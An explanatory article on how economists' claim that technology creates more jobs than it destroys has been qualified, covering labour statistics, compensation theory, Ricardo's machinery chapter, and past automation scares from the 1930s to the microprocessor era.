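# How economists revised the claim that technology creates more jobs than it destroys

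## What did economists claim about technology and jobs?

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines or methods save labour faster than new uses for labour appear. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase famous in 1930, but the fear is older. From the Industrial Revolution onward, most economists held that machines destroy particular jobs, and sometimes whole trades, without lowering employment in the long run. They relied on a theory of why new jobs should replace the lost ones and on the historical record. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) states the popular form of the argument in its title. In farming, for example, the share of American workers fell from about 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, yet the country had no general shortage of work.

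Over the past few decades, studies of laid-off workers, of regions that faced Chinese imports and of places that installed industrial robots have led many economists to qualify this view. Artificial intelligence has made many unsure whether the record still guides the future. The argument is hard to follow, partly because "technology creates more jobs than it destroys" can mean at least four things:

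- The job-count claim: after each new technology, the number of jobs ends up higher than before.
- The long-run employment claim: technological progress does not lower the share of people in work once the economy has adjusted.
- The displaced-worker claim: the people whose jobs disappear find comparable work themselves.
- The wage claim: wages rise for most workers.

People switch between them without noticing, often within a paragraph. To keep them apart, it helps to know what the official statistics measure.

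### The measures

The employment rate is the share of the working-age population that has a job. For the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines this population as all civilians aged 16 or over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. There is no upper age limit, so retired people lower the rate. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as having a job.

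The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which consists of people with jobs plus the unemployed. People without jobs count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks, though those waiting for recall from a temporary layoff need not have looked. Answering a job advertisement counts as looking, but just reading advertisements does not. People who give up looking are therefore no longer counted as unemployed, and they lower the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

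The unemployment rate can hide a fall in employment. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, American unemployment is 4.0 percent in both 2000 and 2024, but the employment rate falls from 64.4 to 60.1 percent. This can also happen within a single month. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), American unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000.

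The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital. It has no direct connection with how many people work.

An invented example shows how these numbers and the four claims can diverge. A town has 125 adults, 100 with jobs and 25 without. A new machine eliminates 20 jobs. Later growth creates 25 jobs, all of which go to newcomers. The town now has 105 jobs, so the job-count claim holds. The 20 people who lost their jobs have not found work, so the displaced-worker claim fails. The statistics depend on where the newcomers came from and whether the 20 keep looking for work.

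| | Before | Newcomers move to the town; the 20 keep looking | Newcomers move to the town; the 20 give up | Newcomers are townspeople who had not worked; the 20 give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 125 | 150 | 150 | 125 |
| Jobs | 100 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Employment rate | 80% | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Participation rate | 80% | 83% | 70% | 84% |
| Unemployment rate | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, the town has more jobs and higher employment and participation rates than before, and its unemployment rate is still zero, but the same 20 people are out of work. So the long-run employment claim can be true of a country where the displaced-worker claim is false.

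The table does not determine what the jobs pay. Suppose the town's income was 1,000 a day before the machine, and 100 workers received 600 of it, or 6 each. The labour share was 60 percent. If income rises to 1,260 and 105 workers receive 630, each still earns 6, but the labour share falls to 50 percent. The owners of the machine receive 230 of the 260 in added income.

### Why a rising job count proves little

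The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* makes the case for technology by noting that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860. But the British population roughly tripled in the same period, and the number of jobs usually grows with population regardless of technology. The increase shows that industrialisation was compatible with a great deal of new work, but not that a larger share of people had work.

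In the United States, the number of people in work rose from 136.9 million in 2000 to 163.5 million in 2025, but the employment rate fell from 64.4 to 59.7 percent. At the 2000 rate, about 13 million more people would have had jobs in 2025. The job count alone does not show this gap. Much of the gap reflects an older population, so it does not measure the harm done by machines.

Job counts for single occupations have the same problem. Bank tellers are a favourite example, because their number rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010 while cash machines spread. But their share of all American workers fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Deloitte's *Technology and people*, which uses the census of England and Wales since 1871, reports one hairdresser for every 1,793 people in 1871 and one for every 287 in recent times. This is a better measure because it allows for population,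 but it covers only hairdressers.

In *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, a paper from a Washington technology-policy think tank, Miller and Atkinson (2013) use job totals as evidence about technology but also supply the best argument against doing so. They write that after every past scare about machines, the number of jobs "always recovered and continued to grow". They also insist that the size of a national workforce depends mainly on demography and culture and has nothing to do with productivity. If they are right about demography, as they largely are for job totals, the recoveries would have happened anyway and are not evidence about technology in either direction.

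### The claim that most economists defended

Earlier economists were mostly careful to distinguish technology's short-run harm to workers from its long-run benefits. This distinction recurs in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015), which follows the argument from the eighteenth century to the Depression. In 1767, Sir James Steuart thought machines would put people out of work only if they arrived very suddenly, and then only for a time. In 1848, John Stuart Mill doubted that improvements often hurt "the labouring classes in the aggregate", which still allows for harm to particular labourers. In 1907, the American economist J. B. Clark wrote that progress could not go on "without causing temporary displacement of laborers". Mokyr and colleagues treat this remark and a similar one by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell as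 roughly the consensus of the profession at the time.

The most eminent dissenter was David Ricardo, who announced in 1821 that he had changed his mind and now thought machinery could harm workers as a class. Even he thought this would happen only in narrow circumstances, and he expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the end.

The consensus covered only the long-run employment claim. It did not include the displaced-worker claim, which Clark's sentence comes close to denying. Some economists, including Wicksell, defended the wage claim, but only over a long horizon. That claim can fail even when employment holds up. In 2014 The Economist reported that British and German employment was reaching new highs after a decade of flat wages.

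One weakness of that claim is that nobody specified how long the long run is. Mokyr and colleagues describe the ruin of Britain's handloom weavers as largely "a one-generation affair", which is a short time in economic history but most of a weaver's working life.

The claim is about cause and effect, but many things besides machines move the employment rate. In the United States it climbed from 56.7 percent in 1955 to 64.4 percent in 2000, mainly because more women took paid jobs. Autor's slides in *Work of the Future* show women's participation rising from 18 percent in 1890 to 60 percent in 2000, while men's fell from 84 to 75 percent. So neither the long rise in the employment rate nor its fall since 2000 is strong evidence about whether technology was harmful. Testing the claim requires estimating what the rate would have been without the machines, which is much harder than measuring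 the actual rate.

### Did economists ever say "always"?

Some economists did claim that technology creates more jobs than it destroys, mostly when talking to the public. The best-known popular version is The Economist's *Previous technological innovation has always delivered more long-run employment, not less*, from January 2014. Retellings usually leave out the words that follow the title, "But things can change". The article's main evidence is that industrial economies found work for the fast-growing population of the twentieth century, so its "always" is closer to the long-run employment claim than to a simple count of jobs. The claim is also about the past, and much of the article lists reasons to worry about the future.

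The academic counterpart appeared a year later in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* by David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Autor 2015). Autor observes that two centuries of automation have not made human labour obsolete. His evidence is that the employment rate rose during the twentieth century and that unemployment shows no long-run increase. He does not claim that this will always be true. He says that "no fundamental economic law" guarantees every adult a living, and that people who worry about automation are entitled to say that the past cannot settle the matter. He also does not defend the claim about displaced workers, noting that a construction worker who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will generally see wages fall.

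Stephen Poloz, then governor of the Bank of Canada, was much less guarded before a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, he said that every technological change in roughly 200 years had created more jobs than it destroyed. The record can't support this, because new technologies arrive together and a rising job total can't show that each one added jobs on balance. In the same answer, Poloz mentioned safety nets for people who are "left behind", and so conceded that the displaced-worker claim is false.

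An older version of the claim was more careful. Atkinson (2016), in *Technology may disrupt occupations, but it won't kill jobs*, quotes James J. Davis, the US Secretary of Labor, who said in 1927 that new industries "have always absorbed the workers displaced by machinery". Davis immediately added that machinery was now developing faster than new industries, and he wondered whether there would be a permanent jobless class. He was a politician rather than an economist, but the later debate also combined a rule drawn from the past with doubt about whether it still applied.

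### Reasoning from the record

A rule of that kind is an induction, an inference from observed cases to one not yet observed. For example, people expect a lake to freeze this winter because it has frozen every winter so far. A base rate quantifies such an expectation as how often an outcome occurred in past cases judged similar to the current one. Those past cases are the reference class. If 2 of 40 bridges built to one design have cracked, the 40 bridges are the reference class and the base rate of cracking is 5 percent.

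Miller and Atkinson cite a finding from the consultancy McKinsey that only 1 percent of the 71 ten-year periods in the United States between 1929 and 2009 combined rising productivity with falling employment. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the periods overlap. For example, 1950–1960 and 1951–1961 share nine years, and the full 80 years contain only eight separate decades. The figure is also based only on the number of jobs.

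In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the number of jobs rose in all six decades from 1960 to 2020, but the employment rate rose in four. If the decades run from 1959 to 2019 instead, so that the last one ends before the pandemic, the employment rate rose in five. Six decades is a small enough sample that shifting the dates by one year changes the result. These figures also don't show whether technology caused the changes in employment.

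Technology's track record on jobs also depends on which cases are counted. Quartz counts farm machinery, electrification and office computers as past waves of automation, which gives a perfect record on a handful of cases. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing for Project Syndicate, treats the industrial age as a single period of two hundred years with no sharply rising trend in unemployment. But Rogoff also recalls that another economist, Wassily Leontief, worried that workers might become obsolete as horses did. If the cases include every kind of muscle or mind that machines have replaced, they include horses, and the record is no longer perfect. Whether the base rate is still reliable depends on whether the process that produced the old cases is still at work.

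Even so, inductions of this sort can make testable predictions, which is a merit. In 2016, Atkinson forecast that American unemployment and participation rates in 2040 would be much like those at the time. Between 2016 and 2025, participation went from 62.8 to 62.4 percent and unemployment from 4.9 to 4.3 percent. The forecast has held so far, but the hardest fifteen years are still to come.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

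Economists can use national job totals to test the job-count claim, but very little else if the population is growing. They can use national employment rates over many decades to help test the long-run employment claim, but only if they can separate the effect of machines from the effects of ageing and women's entry into paid work.

Testing the displaced-worker claim requires following the same people for years after a layoff, because an average for a town or country mixes people who lost jobs with people who took the new ones. Research on Chinese import competition, used here as a stand-in for machines, relies heavily on comparing local areas more and less exposed to imports. These comparisons test whether a place's employment rate recovers, and they test the displaced-worker claim only when they also track individuals. Studies of industrial robots compare employment rates and wages across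 areas in the same way, so they bear on the long-run employment claim and the wage claim, though a gap between two areas does not by itself give the national effect. Research that breaks jobs into tasks bears mainly on wages and the labour share.

The data on artificial intelligence cover only a few years. They can show early displacement in particular occupations, but the long-run claim is about employment after the economy has adjusted. Polls show how many economists still believe the four claims, but they don't test any of them.

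## Why should new jobs replace the ones that machines take?

Economists who expected employment to recover after each new machine could point to past recoveries and to an explanation for them. They argued that compensation mechanisms, such as falling prices or new investment, create demand for labour after machines have displaced some workers. If these mechanisms explain the past recoveries, employment should keep recovering for as long as the conditions they depend on last.

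### Lower prices

Piva and Vivarelli (2017), in *Technological Change and Employment*, trace the best-known mechanism to Steuart. A machine lowers the cost of making a product, competition forces firms to lower its price, and people buy more of it, so firms need more workers to make it. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 2, a 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about 2 percent.

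Bessen (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that an industry's employment is its output divided by its output per worker. Suppose output per worker doubles, firms compete, and wages are the only production cost, so the price halves. The quantity sold then grows by a factor of 2^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Because each worker makes twice as much, employment changes by a factor of 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1).

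In a hypothetical cloth trade, 100 weavers each make 10 yards and earn £10 a day. The trade sells 1,000 yards a day at £1 a yard. Then a new loom lets each weaver make 20 yards a day, and the price falls to 50p.

| Price elasticity (e) | Yards sold | Change in employment, 2^(e−1) | Weavers needed | Spending on cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | × 0.71 | 71 | £707 |
| 1 | 2,000 | × 1 | 100 | £1,000 |
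| 2 | 4,000 | × 2 | 200 | £2,000 |

Sales rise in every row, but employment in weaving falls if the elasticity is below 1. Employment also depends on competition. If a single firm owned the new loom and kept the price at £1, it would still sell 1,000 yards and need only 50 weavers, whatever the elasticity.

Elasticities also change over time. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for cotton cloth in the United States was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it went from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Elasticity falls because people buy cloth for its most valuable uses first. When cloth is expensive, most people own few clothes, and a price cut brings in many new buyers. Once everyone has enough shirts and curtains, a further cut hardly raises demand. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold,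 but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in the weaving industry fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, partly because of imports.

Bessen calls these elasticities very rough, and they come from a model that assumes a particular spread of uses for each product. But they fall so much that a moderate error would not change the conclusion. So a century of rising employment in an industry is weak evidence about the next century, even if the machines keep improving at the same pace.

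### Spending on other goods

When demand for cloth is inelastic, the displaced weavers have to find work in other trades. In the first row of the table, buyers spend £293 a day less on cloth and can spend that money on something else. If other goods also cost £10 per day of labour, it pays for 29 workers, as many as weaving has lost. With an elasticity of 2, buyers spend an extra £1,000 a day on cloth, and other trades lose 100 workers to weaving. Total employment is the same in all three cases, and people have more cloth.

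In his *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say supposes that grinding flour by hand would take twenty men, at a cost of 12,000 francs a year. A mill that does the same work costs 20,000 francs once. Say describes the saving as an increase in consumers' income that costs nobody anything. He considers this the most important effect of machinery, though perhaps the least visible.

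The wages that displaced workers lose create a problem for the whole mechanism. In the cloth example, 29 weavers lose £293 a day. Until they find work, they have that much less to spend, which cancels the £293 that other buyers have saved. Spending on other goods doesn't rise at first, so no other trade has a reason to hire. Piva and Vivarelli find this objection in Malthus, Sismondi and Mill. For hiring to start, somebody has to spend money before earning it: the weavers can run down their savings, a firm can borrow to expand, or the state can pay relief. The weavers must also be able to do the new work, and that work must require people.

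### Profits, wages and the making of machines

If competitors are slow to copy a new machine, its first owner can keep the product's price up and keep the savings as extra profit. Ricardo, and later Alfred Marshall, expected such owners to invest this profit and so create jobs. That happens if they invest promptly and in things that need labour. Firms that expect poor sales may hold on to the money, and firms that spend it on more labour-saving machines create fewer jobs than they would by opening another workshop of the old kind.

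Lower wages can also lead to new jobs. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, until employers find it worth hiring people for work they would otherwise give to machines or leave undone. This works only if wages can fall and people can do the machines' work. A car wash might return to washing by hand if labour were cheap enough, but an oil refinery would not return to moving oil in buckets. Lower wages also mean that workers buy less, which discourages hiring. The mechanism supports the claim that employment recovers in the long run but weakens the claim about wages, since people get their jobs back by accepting less pay.

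In the 1950s and 1960s, unions won their members a share of the gains from new technology, and the members' spending helped create jobs to replace those lost. Piva and Vivarelli think this mechanism has weakened a great deal since then.

Say also counted the work of building the machines as compensation, but few economists rely on this argument now. If building a loom took as much labour as the loom saves over its life, nobody would gain by buying it, so building machines can replace only part of the work lost. Machine-makers also use machines, and a new machine often replaces a worn-out one that needed replacing anyway.

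The effects described so far come from cheaper ways to make existing goods. New goods create jobs more directly, although they can also replace older goods, as the compact disc replaced vinyl records. Piva and Vivarelli tested this distinction on industry data from 11 European countries for 1998–2011. Research spending, which they link mainly to new products, was associated with higher employment, but only in medium- and high-technology industries. Investment in equipment and buildings, which often brings in labour-saving methods, was associated with lower employment.

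Vivarelli concluded in an earlier survey, *Innovation and Employment*, that compensation always operates but that nobody can assume in advance that it will be complete. That seems to be an accurate summary of the theory, which gives reasons to expect new jobs and some idea of what would prevent them, but does not guarantee that they will replace all the jobs lost.

### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo held the optimistic view for most of his career, then wrote the most famous argument against it. The 1821 edition of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* sets out his old opinion before withdrawing it. In his example, machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. (If the price falls to a quarter, the price elasticity of demand is 0.5.) Some stocking-makers lose their jobs. But the capital that employed them still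 exists, and its owners want a return, so they will use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo had no doubt that they could find buyers, because he agreed with Adam Smith that the desire for conveniences and ornaments has no limit.

According to *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, from the standard edition of his works, Ricardo had told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, and he said much the same in an 1820 letter to the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch. In March 1821 McCulloch, partly under Ricardo's influence, declared in print that no improvement in machinery could possibly reduce the demand for labour. A few weeks later McCulloch received the new edition of the *Principles*, with its chapter "On Machinery", and complained bitterly of the chapter's "extreme erroneousness". Ricardo replied that his new conclusions were as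 demonstrable as the truths of geometry.

Nobody knows exactly what changed Ricardo's mind. His friend Mallet credited an objection that Mallet had made at one of Ricardo's dinners. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the distress of the handloom weavers is a more likely cause, because Ricardo had already considered and rejected the theoretical argument in 1817, and he entered Parliament in 1819, when the weavers' protests were at a peak.

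The chapter's main example is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. He has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in a stock of food and other necessities, which he uses to pay his workers for the year. He makes a profit of 10 percent, or £2,000, and consumes it. One year he has half of his workers build a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
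|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit consumed | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

In the year the machine is built, the workers still receive £13,000. But only half of them are producing necessities, so only £7,500 worth exists at the end of the year. The capitalist takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His total capital is still £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in necessities. From then on, a smaller workforce and the machine produce £7,500 a year, which covers the wages and his profit.

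The capitalist is no poorer, but his wage bill has fallen by 58 percent. Ricardo explains that he had mistakenly assumed that net and gross produce always rise together. The net produce, which landlords and capitalists live on, is still £2,000, but the gross produce, out of which workers are paid, has fallen from £15,000 to £7,500. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), restated the example in workers instead of pounds. His employer begins with wages for 26 workers and ends with a machine and wages for 13.

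Ricardo concluded that when workers think machinery often harms them, they are not acting from prejudice or error, and that correct economics supports them.

### Replies to Ricardo

Ricardo gave some of the replies himself in the same chapter. He explained that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, while real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings. Machines also make goods cheaper, so capitalists can save more out of the same profit. He expected these savings soon to exceed what the workers had lost, after which demand for labour would be as great as before. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Yet he also thought that demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital. Hollander (2019) remarks that Ricardo seems to be on both sides of the question even within this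 chapter.

McCulloch replied that cheaper goods would raise demand, and that the expansion of production would re-employ the displaced workers, as *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts. This doesn't quite answer the example, in which production contracts. The underlying disagreement is whether a profitable machine can reduce total output.

Wicksell argued that displaced workers find new jobs because they offer to work for less. Other employers take them on, and what they produce there adds to total output. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, sums up Wicksell's conclusion that technological progress raises output and preserves jobs, and that everyone benefits if profit-sharing goes with it. Profit-sharing matters because the workers accept lower wages to get their new jobs.

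Piva and Vivarelli also regard a fall in total output as extremely unlikely, though they note that Paul Samuelson proved mathematically in the 1980s that Ricardo's case is possible. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) worked out the conditions the example requires. In one version, the machine must suit only a particular grade of land, and landlords receive the gain as higher rent. If the extra rent is at least £8,250 a year, more than four times the capitalist's profit, and landlords spend it on goods made by labour alone, total employment rises despite the layoffs on the farm. Freni and Salvadori add that the strong assumptions are meant to isolate the effect and do not show that it is rare.

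Ricardo's second example gets less attention and is harder to answer. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that he would produce more by feeding horses the food that 50 of the men eat, so he replaces those 50 with horses. Total output can then rise while the demand for labour falls, so arguing that output never falls does not answer the example. The displaced men need work in manufacturing or as servants, and whether they find it depends on how much richer the farmer has become.

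### Marx and Keynes

*The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of Marx's *Capital* (1867), attacks the idea that a machine frees enough capital to re-employ the people it displaces. Marx imagined a carpet factory that pays 100 workers £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 and spends the £1,500 saved on machinery, which leaves no money to rehire them. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could employ at most 16 of the 50. The 50 also stop buying goods, which threatens the jobs of the people who make them.

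Marx accepted that machinery could raise employment in other industries, since making four times as much cloth, for example, takes four times as much raw material. But he denied that this helped the workers it displaced, because newcomers would fill many of the vacancies. His argument is therefore strongest against the claim about displaced workers. He also doubted that new industries mattered much. In the 1861 census of England and Wales, gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed 94,145 people, by his count a little over 1 percent of the working population. Later industries such as car-making employed far more, and few people in 1861 could have foreseen them.

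Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought people's absolute needs, the ones they feel regardless of how their neighbours live, might soon be satisfied, and that within a century they might share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The employment rate could stay high in such a world, but only because each job had fewer hours. His remark was therefore not a forecast that the lost jobs would come back, though people often cite it as one.

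The word "temporary" can also mislead. Piva and Vivarelli point out that new machines arrive all the time, so slow compensation is enough to produce lasting unemployment. If machines displace 2 percent of workers every year and each of them takes three years to find another job, about 6 percent of workers are always unemployed, even though each person is out of work only temporarily.

### The lump of labour fallacy

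Many economists answer fears about machines by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. People make this mistake when they assume that a loom that does the work of 29 weavers must leave the country with 29 fewer jobs. In the cloth example, the number of weaving jobs can fall to 71 or rise to 200, and other trades adjust as well.

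But if the amount of work is not fixed, it can fall as well as rise. People can also worry about machines without assuming that it is fixed. Ricardo believed that human wants had no limit, and he repeated this in the same chapter in which he changed his mind about machines.

Unlimited wants guarantee unlimited demand for goods, but making goods does not necessarily require labour. Bessen's formula applies only while people still do part of the work. Once machines do all of it, demand for the product no longer affects employment, however elastic it is. This has rarely happened to a whole occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. But economic theory does not imply that later machines will replace whole occupations as rarely. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a letter of June 1821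 in which Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor".

Machines can also lower wages, even when they raise workers' average output. The most an employer will pay for one more worker depends on how much that worker would add, which economists call the marginal product. Imagine a warehouse where ten people pack 1,000 parcels a day and an eleventh would add 90. After the owner installs packing machines, the ten pack 2,000 parcels, but an eleventh would add only 30. Average output has doubled, but the most the owner would pay for another worker has fallen by two-thirds.

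Acemoglu and Johnson explain that average and marginal product rise together under some common assumptions. One is the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which they are always proportional. Another is that doubling all inputs doubles output and firms can get more capital without its cost rising. Neither assumption has to hold, and automation tends to make average and marginal product diverge. Acemoglu and Johnson expect wages to rise when workers have the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, and either firms also create new tasks for people or growing industries hire enough of them. Under Wicksell's mechanism, everyone can in principle find a job at some wage, but nothing keeps that wage high enough to live on.

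## Why did earlier predictions of mass unemployment fail?

Compensation mechanisms explain how new jobs could appear, but the long-run employment claim gets most of its authority from the historical record. New jobs appeared several times after serious people had predicted that they wouldn't.

### From farms to factories to services

The biggest case of a sector shrinking without mass unemployment is American agriculture, which employed 41 percent of workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Unemployment was about 5 percent in 1900 and 4 percent in 2000, and the employment rate rose over the century.

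Farm employment fell because productivity grew faster than demand for food. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that farm productivity had grown by 5.7 percent a year since the war, while farm output had grown by only 1.4 percent. Farms therefore needed about 4 percent fewer hours of work each year, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The cloth trade follows the same pattern, on a smaller scale, when its elasticity of demand is below 1.

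Households spent the savings on other things. Manufacturing grew first, and in 1964 it provided about 27 percent of the jobs that the Commission counted. Its share has since fallen, as farming's did, to about 8 percent of payroll jobs, while health care, education, shops and offices have grown. Some of the new jobs were clearly linked to the new machines. Autor notes that cars displaced blacksmiths and stable hands but led to roadside motels and fast food. Others, such as cutting hair or serving restaurant meals, were linked only in that people bought more of these services as they grew richer.

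People could have taken the productivity gains entirely as leisure. Autor estimates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Very few wanted to work that little, but people did take part of the gains as leisure. The share of people in work held up while the hours each person worked fell. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates that yearly hours per worker in the rich Western economies fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998.

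### The 1930s

American unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, and some economists blamed machines. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague wrote that tractors and factory machines would continue to displace workers faster than the economy reabsorbed them, and that age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines". She blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs.

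Unemployment was still about 15 percent in 1940, but it fell to close to 1 percent by 1944 and settled at around 4 percent after the war. If machines had caused the joblessness of the 1930s, it should have returned and been worse, because productivity was growing faster. The Commission estimated that output per hour grew 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the war and 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Clague was Commissioner of Labor Statistics from 1946 to 1965, so he could follow how his forecast turned out.

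Most economists now attribute the Depression to a collapse in spending, and Mokyr and colleagues note that people tend to blame technology for slumps that weak demand explains better. But World War II ended mass unemployment, as the government placed huge orders and put millions of people in uniform. The episode is therefore good evidence that machines were not the main cause, but not that displaced farm workers would have found new jobs without government intervention.

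### The automation debate of the 1960s

American unemployment rose gradually from about 3 percent in 1953 to above 5 percent at the end of the decade, and was higher after each boom than after the one before. Computers were arriving in factories and offices, and a February 1961 *TIME* article, "The Automation Jobless", warned that the new industries had few jobs for unskilled workers. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee calls the mood of the mid-1960s an "automation panic".

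In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (in automation, weapons and human rights) wrote to President Johnson that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken", and that the economy could now support everyone in comfort whether or not they worked (Autor 2014, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*). Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the economic historian Robert Heilbroner. A year later Heilbroner wrote that machines would take over the filing, checking and calculating done by office workers, and eventually make human labour redundant.

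In response, Congress created the National Commission. According to The New York Review of Books, only two of its fourteen members were economists, Howard Bowen and Robert Solow. The others included the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr., who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

The Commission calculated how fast output had to grow to keep unemployment from rising. When output per hour rises, the same output takes fewer workers, and when the labour force grows, more people want jobs. Output therefore has to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, minus any fall in average hours. For the coming years, the Commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by 1.9 percent. If average hours fell by 0.4 percent a year, output would have to grow by 2.8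 + 1.9 − 0.4 = 4.3 percent a year.

From 1953 to 1960, output grew only 2.4 percent a year. The Commission calculated that growth 0.4 percentage points a year faster would have prevented the rise in unemployment. After 1960, growth averaged a little over 4.5 percent a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 percent.

The arithmetic alone can't show that weak demand was to blame, because output could also have grown slowly if the unemployed lacked the skills that automated industry needed. The tax cut of 1964 provided a test. If a lack of skills was the problem, extra spending should have produced shortages of skilled workers and done little for everyone else. Instead, unemployment fell most among the least educated. In 1965 the rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent for people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent for high-school graduates,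 and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent for college graduates.

The Commission explained this by picturing the labour market as a queue with the most attractive workers at the front. Employers hire from the front and go further back when business is good. In a slump the least educated are out of work whatever the state of technology, and people can easily mistake this for evidence that machines have made them useless.

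The Commission therefore concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment was 3.8 percent in February 1966, the month it reported, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The Vietnam War was adding to demand by then, but most of the fall in unemployment had come earlier.

People who quote the slogan often leave out its conditions. The Commission said policymakers must continually make demand keep up with productivity. It proposed an initial $2 billion for about 500,000 public service jobs for people whom employers passed over, and it asked Congress to study a minimum income. It also limited itself to the next ten years. Five members, including Reuther, still complained that the report lacked urgency.

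The Commission also wrote that if unemployment crept up again, it would be "the fault of public policy". Its employment projections for 1975 assumed 3 percent unemployment. The actual rate was 8.5 percent, after an oil shock and a deep recession. Few economists would blame automation for that, but the Commission had attributed any rise in unemployment to policy in advance, so no rise could have disproved its claim. The tax cut is much better evidence, because it could have failed to reduce unemployment.

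### The microprocessor scare

The next alarm followed the microprocessor, which put a computer's processing unit on one cheap chip. In 1978 the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a documentary about what might happen to British workers. That same year, the French officials Simon Nora and Alain Minc told their president that computers might cut bank staffing by as much as 30 percent in ten years. In 1979 the British trade unionists Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman published *The Collapse of Work*.

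Predictions that computers would cause mass unemployment seemed right for a while. British unemployment rose from about 5 percent in 1979 to nearly 12 percent in 1984, and American unemployment rose from 5.8 percent in 1979 to 9.7 percent in 1982. But central banks had raised interest rates steeply to stop inflation, which is enough to explain a severe recession. After the recession, American unemployment fell to 5.3 percent by 1989, and the employment rate rose from 59.9 to 63.0 percent over the decade, while computers became much more widespread. British unemployment took longer to fall, but was about 5 percent in the early 2000s. French unemployment stayed around 10 percent for much of the 1990s. All three countries had the same computer chips, so the differences in their unemployment must come largely from something else.

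In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) examined how computers had affected American jobs in the three decades since the personal computer arrived. He sorted workers into five broad occupational groups, because a narrow trade can shrink while a related one grows. Desktop publishing, for example, reduced the number of typographers but increased the number of graphic designers. In the three groups that used computers most, jobs had grown faster than the labour force. Only manufacturing had a net loss, of about 5 million jobs, and growth elsewhere more than offset it. Bessen also reported that the average worker's pay had stagnated.

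In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years the world might need as little as 2 percent of its current labour force to make all the goods it wanted. Thirty years later, in 2025, farming alone still employed about a quarter of the world's workers.

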